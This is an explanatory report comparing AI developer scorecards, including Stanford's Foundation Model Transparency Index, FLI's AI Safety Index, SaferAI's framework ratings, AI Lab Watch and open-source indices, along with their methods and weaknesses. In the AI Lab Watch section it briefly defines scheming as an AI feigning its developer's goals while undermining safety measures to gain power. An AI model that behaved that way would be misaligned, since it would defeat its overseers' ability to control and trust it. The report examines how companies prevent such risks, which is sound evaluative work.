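# Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index compared with other AI developer scorecards

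## Transparency: what Stanford's index measures

A developer scorecard is a published rating of the companies that build large AI models. Most of these companies make foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A scorecard grades a company on what it publishes, how it handles risk, or how much of its model it releases, whereas a benchmark tests the model itself, for instance on mathematics problems.

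Anyone who makes a scorecard has to decide which companies to rate, which indicators to use (the individual questions or criteria for scoring a company), what evidence to accept, who does the scoring, and how to combine the scores. Each of these choices can move a company up or down a ranking even if nothing changes at the company. The evidence can be limited to what a company has already put online, or it can include answers the company writes for the scorecard. The scorers can be the scorecard maker's own staff or an outside panel. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has separate chapters on choosing indicators, choosing companies and collecting evidence, and it has an independent review panel.

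Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rates transparency, meaning public access to information about a model and the company that builds it. The first edition came out in October 2023, and the third was still the latest in early December 2026. A team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT announced the third edition on 9 December 2025 in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of 40.69 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, when the indicators were different. Each score is based on one flagship model that represents the company. The participating companies picked theirs as of May 2025, so the scores describe what companies disclosed about models that are now at least a year and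 a half old.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question, and a company's score is the number of yeses. The indicators fall into three domains, which range from the resources used to build a model to the people who use it.

The upstream domain has 34 indicators on the data, labor, computing power and money that go into a model. To get the point for data size, a developer must state how much data it trained on, separately for text, images and so on, to at least one significant figure. IBM got it by reporting 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which houses the index.

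The model domain has 30 indicators on the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release. One of them, train-test overlap, covers whether the developer measures and publishes how much of its test material also appeared in the training data. Such overlap can inflate test results, since the model may have seen the answers. No company earned the point for this indicator.

The remaining 36 indicators are downstream and cover how people use the model, what the company's policies allow, and how the company monitors problems after release. All 13 companies earned the point for the indicator on permitted, restricted and prohibited uses.

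Every indicator counts the same, so topics with more indicators have more weight in the total score. Training data acquisition is worth 12 points, while risks and mitigations built into the model are worth five each. A company can therefore gain more points by documenting its data acquisition than by documenting its model's risks. This weighting is defensible for a general transparency index, but it affects how useful the totals are to readers who care mostly about safety.

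Upstream scores also explain much of the ranking. Companies averaged 9.2 of 34 points upstream, 13.8 of 30 on the model and 17.8 of 36 downstream, and upstream scores ranged from 0 (Midjourney and Mistral) to 34 (IBM). Anthropic earned only 3 of its 46 points upstream but got about two thirds of the other 66 available, so its middling total mostly reflects how little it disclosed about training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues give two likely reasons why companies withhold this information. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies may see their computing investments as a competitive edge. They add that IBM's full marks and the zeros of others show how much disclosure depends on each company's choice.

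### How the 2025 scores came about

The team rewrote the indicators in early 2025 and had its advisory board and outside researchers review them. Of the 100 indicators, 9 carried over unchanged, 36 derive from older ones, and 55 are new. Some of the old ones had been too easy to satisfy. For example, a company could get credit for disclosing its model's capabilities by clearly describing several of them, even incompletely. The new rule requires the company to list the capabilities it specifically optimized for in the later stages of training.

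In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to each submit a report answering all 100 questions, and seven did. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30%. The team then picked six of the others for their importance and prepared reports on them itself, leaving ten companies without a score. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

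For the six reports it wrote itself, the team searched company websites, technical documents, code repositories and regulatory filings, and also ran an AI agent over the same material. The agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on 8. The team merged both sets of findings, but people decided all the scores.

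Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. That rate is good, but a little less impressive than it sounds, because most answers were no and two people guessing no at the same rate would agree more than half the time.

Finally, every company, including those that had not submitted a report, received its provisional scores and could respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose 9.7 points, from about 31 to the final 40.7. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66.

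The table gives the results. The details of the flagship models and who wrote each report come from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Company | Flagship model | Who prepared the report | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Company | 66 |
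| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Stanford's team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Stanford's team | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Stanford's team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Stanford's team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Stanford's team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Stanford's team | 14 |

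The large gaps are probably real. IBM is far ahead of everyone, and xAI and Midjourney are far behind the middle group. The order within the middle group is much less certain. Only six points separate Google, Amazon and OpenAI, less than the average company gained by responding to its draft scores, so a more diligent reply from one of them could have changed their order.

Most of the computing power, energy and cost figures behind IBM's 95 are for Granite 3.0 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters that cost an estimated $10 million to build. Disclosing what went into it presumably gives away less than the same disclosure would for a leading chatbot. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

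### What a point means

A company earns a point for disclosing a practice or figure, usually regardless of how good that practice or figure is. IBM got the energy point by estimating that one training run used 757 megawatt-hours, and it would have earned the same point for an estimate a thousand times higher. Similarly, the web-crawling indicator requires a company to name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out, including whether the crawler respects robots.txt, the file in which site owners state what crawlers may visit. As the rule is worded, a company could apparently admit to ignoring robots.txt and still earn the point.

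A minority of indicators depend on conduct. A company gets the open weights point only if it releases its model's weights (the trained numerical parameters) for anyone to download, and the bug bounty point only if it runs a public program that rewards people for reporting flaws. Publishing a risk evaluation also requires doing one. Only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Companies get that point for evaluating and reporting, whatever the results were.

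Companies can earn some points by saying that they don't have the information. The team introduced this rule in 2025, partly after talking to companies. A developer that trains its model on rented machines may not know how much electricity they used, because the cloud provider holds that figure, but it can still get the point if it says so and names the provider. The rule on the pay and working conditions of people who produce training data is even looser, because a developer can score by disclosing that it is not aware of those conditions. Such disclosures can help a regulator, who at least knows whom to ask after learning that the cloud provider has the energy figures. But two companies with the same point may have told the public very different amounts. Writer, for instance, got full marks on usage data, although Wan and colleagues describe it as lacking key information about how its customers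 use its models. They also found no company that publishes detailed statistics on the amount of usage.

A company can also earn a point when a contract forbids it to disclose the information. One indicator covers what a company pays for licensed data. IBM got the point by saying that it paid a license fee to three of its suppliers and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbade disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* explains that Anthropic got no point because it answered that the information was proprietary but did not claim that a contract prevented it from answering.

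The same two reports show how much easier the test is for a company with a simple data pipeline. IBM stated that it does not train on its customers' data and that it acquired no new data made by people. Those two statements earned it all five points for user data, notices to users, human data sources, instructions to data workers and working conditions. Anthropic uses both kinds of data and got one of the five points. Not using customer data may well be good practice, but IBM earned these points because it had less to disclose.

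Yes-or-no scoring also gives no credit for partial answers. Anthropic wrote that its data cleaning used several methods, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers withheld the point, in part because the word "including" left it unclear whether the list was complete. Anthropic also published detailed standards for the wellbeing of its data workers but not their pay, and again scored zero. This strictness makes the scoring more consistent, but it also means that a zero can represent anything from no disclosure to a nearly complete answer.

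### Does the index measure cooperation?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points. Stanford's team prepared the reports for the other six, which averaged 25. A reader could object that the index mostly measures how willing a company is to write its own report.

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to companies using the reports to disclose information that was not public before or that an outsider would have struggled to find, such as an internal organization chart. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored, compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. Another explanation they give is that companies that decline to write a report are more secretive in general.

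Six indicators offer a check for general secrecy because they cover information that has to be public already, such as open weights, a change log and terms of use. The team could find this information without the companies' help. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. All 13 companies got the points for a change log and terms of use, so the two groups differ only on the other four indicators, where the averages are 2.6 and 1.5, a substantial difference. Six indicators and 13 companies are thin evidence, but they suggest that general secrecy accounts for more of the gap than the six-point averages alone would indicate.

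The 59% figure is weaker evidence for the paper's main explanation than it seems. IBM scored on every upstream indicator, so any upstream indicator that all six non-reporting companies failed counts as one that "only" report-writers met, even if IBM was the only company to meet it.

Individual companies' results complicate the objection further. OpenAI wrote its own report and still got at most three upstream points. Anthropic did not write one but outscored four companies that did. Anthropic and DeepSeek both talked with the team at length after receiving their draft scores, and they ended up with the highest scores among the six. The data can't show whether talking to the team raises a score or whether less secretive companies are more willing to talk.

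The index clearly measures cooperation in part, and this is partly intentional. Stanford publishes the reports, so a company makes information public by filling one in. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators this way. Close comparisons between companies that filled in reports and those that did not require more caution. Meta's 31 is only five points above Alibaba's 26, and Meta could supply answers for its report directly, while the team had to search for Alibaba's. The same caution applies to changes over time for Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

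Some companies have more to gain from taking part than others. The top three all sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about training data and safeguards because they take on some of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues put Amazon in the same category, but it scored only 39, so demand from business customers can't fully explain the high scores. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the runner-up.

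The index team discloses that CRFM and its parent institute, which host the index, have partnerships with IBM, Google and other companies in the index, and states that these did not affect the scores. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores, according to the paper, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until 2020, and Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024. Percy Liang held a postdoctoral position at Google more than a decade ago and co-founded the AI company Together AI, which is not in the index. Stanford publishes the answer, score and reason for each indicator, so readers can check for themselves whether IBM's points follow from the rules.

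## Safety practice: what the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch measure

Safety practice is what a company does, or commits to do, about harm from its models. It differs from disclosure because a company could publish its training data and electricity use but have no plan for a model that can help someone build a weapon, or could test its models thoroughly but keep the results to itself. Three scorecards try to grade safety practice: the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the ratings from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI risk management, and AI Lab Watch, a website run by one researcher.

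All three rely mainly on public documents, so a secretive company tends to look careless. FLI acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also leaves out some important practices, such as spending on model weight security, because companies rarely disclose them.

### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

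The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. In early December it was still the edition listed on the Future of Life Institute's home page. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has run on its current models, including tests by outsiders. Promises to test don't count.
- Current harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
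- Safety frameworks (4): the company's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on regulation.

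FLI's staff gather evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered for this edition. Seven outside experts then grade the companies. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. Each expert grades only the domains that fit their background, giving every company one letter grade per domain and deciding how much each indicator matters. FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

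| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
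| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. FLI appears to round down to the nearest grade boundary, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, though one passage in the report gives OpenAI a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, from December 2025, so its downgrade may reflect a very small change.

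Small gaps also depend on individual reviewers. If all seven graded a domain and one raised a company's grade there by a full letter, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.024. That is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba, and about what OpenAI needed for a C+. The effect would be larger with fewer reviewers. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. The gaps between Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai are far too large for one reviewer's grade to explain.

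Existential safety is the weakest domain. Anthropic and OpenAI lead with a D+, although the report's text gives the highest grade as C-. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy", but rated them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Since all six domains count equally, each of this domain's four indicators has, on average, 2.5 times the influence of each of the ten on information sharing.

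#### Expert discretion

Experts who set their own weights can respond to a serious problem that a checklist would treat as one item among many, but they are also more likely to treat companies unevenly. For example, FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral actively sought defense work. Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, whereas a fixed rule would have required them to consider it for all nine companies. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms.

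FLI acknowledges that expert discretion can conflict with consistent grading. Its main safeguard is to give all reviewers the same evidence and a grading scale with absolute standards, so that they don't grade companies against each other.

Comparing companies from different countries is harder still. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies work under binding rules and government standards. FLI gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain and warns them that a lack of voluntary commitments may partly reflect this difference. This is reasonable, but the reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law. They described a strategy of deferring entirely to government guidance on existential safety as "complete passivity."

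#### Points for answering the survey

Two of the information-sharing indicators are open to a more specific objection. One records whether a company answered FLI's own survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

The survey indicator is easier to defend. FLI uses the survey to fill gaps in public information, for instance about whistleblower protections, so a company that answers is sharing information. The direct effect on scores is also small, since answering adds at most 0.07 points overall if the ten indicators in the domain count equally. This could have decided the order of Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which did not, but not the order of any other two companies ranked next to each other. Answers probably matter more as evidence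 for other indicators.

The statement indicator is harder to justify as a measure of safety. A company that is careful with its own models might still refuse to sign because it thinks a ban is bad policy. The indicator is there because the domain also covers "public messaging", as its full name states, but it still rewards agreement with a policy position.

### SaferAI's ratings of written commitments

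SaferAI grades only what companies have put in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria. A company that runs excellent tests but doesn't commit to them in its framework gets no credit for them. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents. SaferAI later narrowed the scope because frameworks are formal commitments, whereas a research paper may describe something the company did once, and because large companies publish much more than small ones.

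The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing them (including how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governing the whole process. Each criterion gets one of seven scores:

- 0%: the framework doesn't mention it.
- 10%: the framework barely acknowledges it.
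- 25%: it gives some information, but details are sparse.
- 50%: it has a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: it gives substantial detail, with minor gaps.
- 90%: it is comprehensive.
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard.

Firm wording scores higher than phrases like "we may consider". The overall score is a weighted average.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
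|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
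| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and note that other industries had decades to develop such practices. They calculate that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying each other, but they would still be only about halfway to the standard.

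SaferAI's fixed criteria and published reasoning make its scores easier to check than FLI's. It publishes a score for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, along with its reasons and quotes from the company's framework. Scoring still requires judgment, since the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed isn't sharp. Stelling and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest, because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third.

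SaferAI's choice of companies affects the bottom of its table. It scored only the 12 companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Mistral made the same promise but had not published a framework, so it has no score. Cohere, which did publish one, ranks last with 8%.

#### Commitments and conduct

The biggest weakness of grading documents is that companies may not do what they wrote. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests, and the final framework, released a month after the model, no longer contained them. Grading documents can also underrate a company that has good internal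 practices but never wrote them down.

They reply that companies should document these practices publicly, since outsiders can't hold a company to commitments it hasn't made. The argument is stronger where breaking a commitment has consequences. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large AI developer violates its own framework. But a company can write a detailed commitment to a bad process, and SaferAI's method would not detect that.

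This limitation is easy to miss because the top step of the scale refers to exemplary "implementation", even though SaferAI looks only at documents. A company could therefore earn a high score before implementing anything. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) follows the scale's wording and describes 100% as meaning that a company has implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way.

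Frameworks also change. The paper's 34% for Anthropic is a score for its May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. FLI's reviewers, who graded the newer policy, found that Anthropic had made a pause depend partly on what competitors do. One wrote that this retreat had weakened safety frameworks across the industry. They still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B-. FLI dates SaferAI's latest ratings to July 2026, so the paper's figures are best read as scores for the earlier frameworks.

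### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch (2025) covers seven companies and focuses on preventing catastrophes from future, more powerful AI. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, listed actions that companies should take, grouped them into seven categories and scored the companies using public information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. The table shows the scores as of 13 July 2025; he later adjusted some category scores by a few points.

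| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
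| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Scheming here means an AI pretends to share its developer's goals while undermining safety measures to gain power. The extreme security category covers protecting model weights and code even from the most capable state hackers. The two categories together make up a third of the total score, and no company scored above 8% in either.

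Stein-Perlman describes the scores and weights as largely judgment calls and writes on the site that he endorses "the words more than the numbers". When he announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), one reader asked why the site had so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them. He replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Another reader called them guesswork and asked what a score of 37% or 100% was supposed to mean. SaferAI explains its scores better, through written definitions.

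The weights matter little. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and the only change in order would be a tie between Meta and xAI. The results depend more on the judgments behind the category scores. Meta's 5%, for instance, comes almost entirely from its safety research, so it would score close to zero under a stricter view of what counts as useful research.

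### Risk thresholds and whistleblowing

A risk threshold is a level of danger or capability at which a company must add safeguards, stop development or take some other action. Stanford's index gives a point for disclosing such thresholds, and seven of its 13 companies got it.

SaferAI looks at whether the thresholds are concrete and measurable. Many frameworks refer to "meaningful uplift" (real help to someone who wants to cause harm) without defining "meaningful". Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. OpenAI did better because one of its thresholds for AI that improves itself is a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. That is specific enough for outsiders to argue about whether OpenAI has reached it. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard for its safeguards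 against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

FLI's reviewers consider thresholds, and who can enforce them, as part of a broader judgment about whether the framework is adequate. They use indicators that FLI adapted from SaferAI. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for defining the harm it aims to avoid, because xAI named figures of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. FLI's reviewers, however, gave xAI's framework a D and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding", since nobody at the company has clearly defined authority to act on them. They also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisory group.

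FLI separates disclosure from quality more explicitly for whistleblowing. One indicator covers how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, another covers how good the policy is, and a third covers how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Even the leaders' policies scored at or near zero on some later steps, such as standards for investigating a report. Meta had not published its policy, but reviewers considered its quality reasonable. They marked Meta down on the third indicator for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticizing the company, and for suppressing dissent in other cases.

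## Openness: what the open-source leaderboards measure

Openness is public access to the model itself. At a minimum, the developer releases the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Stricter definitions also require releasing the training code and data. A developer can be open without being transparent, for instance by releasing weights without saying how it produced them. The reverse is also possible, and Stanford's scores include examples of both.

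For ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning: anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code. A model's weights are much less informative, since they are billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. Some companies release only the weights and still call the model open source. Critics call this open-washing, or marketing a model as open while withholding much of what the label implies.

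The label also has legal value, because the EU's AI Act regulates open-source models more lightly. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, quote a February 2024 draft that exempted models with a free and open license from detailed technical documentation of their training and testing, but still required developers to publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Open Source AI Index, which the two researchers founded at Radboud University in the Netherlands, the Act doesn't define openness. A company could therefore put an open license on one component and claim the exemption for the whole model.

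### The European Open Source AI Index

The index began in July 2023 as Opening Up ChatGPT. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe it as the first global openness index for language models trained to follow instructions, such as chatbots. They relaunched it under its current name in February 2025. It rates models rather than companies and mainly covers models whose makers call them open, so Claude and Gemini are not included.

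The framework has 14 dimensions in three groups:

- Availability (5): the data used to train the base model, the data used to fine-tune it into the version people use, the weights of both versions, and the training code.
- Documentation (6): explanations of the code and the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card, and a datasheet describing the training data.
- Access (3): an installable software package, an unrestricted API (a connection that lets other programs use the model), and open-source licenses for every part of the project.

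The scorers grade each dimension as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0) and add up the points. They link each grade to public evidence, and anyone can suggest corrections. By April 2026 the index's model pages showed only 12 dimensions, leaving out the package and the API.

Because all dimensions count equally, a peer-reviewed paper counts as much as the base model's entire training data, and documentation now makes up half the total. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and note that others might weight data more heavily. They also predict that companies will lobby for the easiest dimensions to count most.

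The data grades are more lenient than they sound. Blankvoort (2026) explains in *Assessing data transparency* that the index accepts any one of four disclosures: a list of the developer's sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset. A list of sources helps a copyright holder find out whether a developer used their work, but nobody can retrain a model from it. Blankvoort advises readers to check for themselves whether an "open-data" model is open enough for their purpose.

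These were the positions of some well-known models when the European Open Source AI Index last updated its ranking, on 27 August 2026:

| Company | Model | Position (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 66 |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 | 71 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 86 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 96 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | 118 |

The top four are YuLan-Mini (from a Chinese university), Apertus (from the Swiss AI Initiative), BLOOMZ (from a research collaboration) and OLMo (from the nonprofit Ai2). In their 2024 survey of 40 text generators and six image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also found research groups at the top, while Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral ranked low. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators had released little besides their weights.

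Small differences in position mean very little. Twelve dimensions with three possible grades each allow only 25 different totals, so many of the 123 models must be tied. For example, the 12 models from XVERSE in 90th place to BitNet in 101st, including Mistral Large 3, are listed in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that they have the same score.

One model's rank is also weak evidence about the company as a whole. Meta's entries range from 16th place, for a speech recognition model, to 117th, for Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen ranked 54th of about 100 models in July 2025, when the entry was for Qwen3. It has since fallen to 118th, but the current entry does not specify the base model, so the fall may reflect a newer and less documented model.

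The ranking is also somewhat out of date. It doesn't include DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. Mistral retired Large 3 at the end of October, and its replacement is also open-weight, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* page.

### Two accusations of open-washing

Mistral released the Mistral 3 family on 2 December 2025, publishing the weights but not the training data. The same day, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of open-washing for treating "open-weight" and "open source" as the same thing. He pointed out that Mistral had recently signed a letter in favor of open data, and argued that such releases overshadow smaller projects that are much more open, such as Apertus.

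The facts support the complaint about data. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page lists two sets of weights, a permissive license, and a model card that mostly covers how to run the model. It lists nothing for the other eight dimensions. If the model card earns half a point, the total is 3.5 out of 12. (The page's link to the model card actually leads to a different company's model, so the index's evidence isn't flawless either.)

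Whether this is open-washing depends on what Mistral called the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announcement labels Large 3 "Open" and accurately describes it as open-weight. But Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes a help page where Mistral refers to its "Open-Source models" while stating that it keeps their training datasets proprietary, which is open-washing by the index's standards.

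The other case is Lumo, an AI assistant that the privacy-focused internet company Proton released in July 2025 and advertised as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025) found that nothing about it was open and called it the least open "open" assistant the index had included. Proton replied that Lumo is a service that runs on open models, including a version of OLMo, rather than a model itself. Dingemanse answered that the only public code he could find was for Lumo's mobile and web apps. Proton had not released the standing instructions it gives the models or its method for choosing which model answers a question.

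Proton reasonably objects that an index of models doesn't suit a service well, and Dingemanse concedes that Lumo may not be unified enough to belong there. But that doesn't justify the advertising, since users can't inspect the parts that determine which model they get and how it behaves. Lumo was still in last place in August 2026.

### How much training data is enough?

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its own Openness Index in December 2025. A model can earn up to 18 points, which the company converts to a scale from 0 to 100:

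- Availability (6 points): access to the weights, and how freely the license lets people use them.
- Data (6 points): access to the training data and its license, averaged over the data for initial training and for later fine-tuning.
- Methodology (6 points): disclosure of the training methods, and release of the training code.

On Artificial Analysis's openness index, a model with open weights, a permissive license and no other disclosures scores 33 out of 100. The current leaders, including Olmo 3, Apertus and K2 Think V2, score 89. They lose two of the 18 available points, which are converted to the 100-point scale, because their data licenses require users to credit the source. Unlike the European index, Artificial Analysis also scores closed models, and OpenAI's o3 gets 6.

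The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves open-source software licenses, uses a pass-or-fail definition instead of a ranking. Developers must release code and weights but, as BigDATAwire (2024) reports, not the training data. They only have to describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. According to OSI's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers could train on anything. Advocates of full release argue that outsiders can't properly reproduce a system or check its security without the data.

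The three openness measures can rate the same disclosure very differently. A developer that describes all its training data thoroughly but shares none of it would meet the OSI's data requirement and satisfy the European index. The strictest measure is the specification from Artificial Analysis, a commercial benchmarking company. Under it, the developer would probably get one of the six data points, because more than one point for access requires releasing a substantial amount of data, and the license points require released data.

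OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) concludes that the OSI's definition did not gain support and that the language has shifted from "open source" to "open weight". OpenUK prefers to assess a model's components separately, and gives Stanford and Radboud as examples of this approach.

### Open weights and Stanford's transparency scores

Grouping Stanford with Radboud is a little misleading, because only a few of the Stanford index's 100 indicators concern the release of weights, code or data. Readers can therefore use its scores to check whether open developers are also transparent.

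Companies whose flagship models have open weights score higher on average on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but mostly because of IBM. Based on the published totals, the five companies with open weights average 50 points, and the eight with closed weights average about 35. Without IBM's 95, the open group averages about 39. The open group's median is 32, lower than the closed group's 37.

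The open developers fall into two groups, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 80.5 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging about 30, below the closed average. Writer scored 72 with closed weights, more than any open developer except IBM. The grouping also depends on which model Stanford scored. Mistral is in the closed group because its flagship was Mistral Medium 3, although the company releases the weights of other models. Counting Mistral, which scored 18, as open would cut the gap between the averages from 15 points to about 7.

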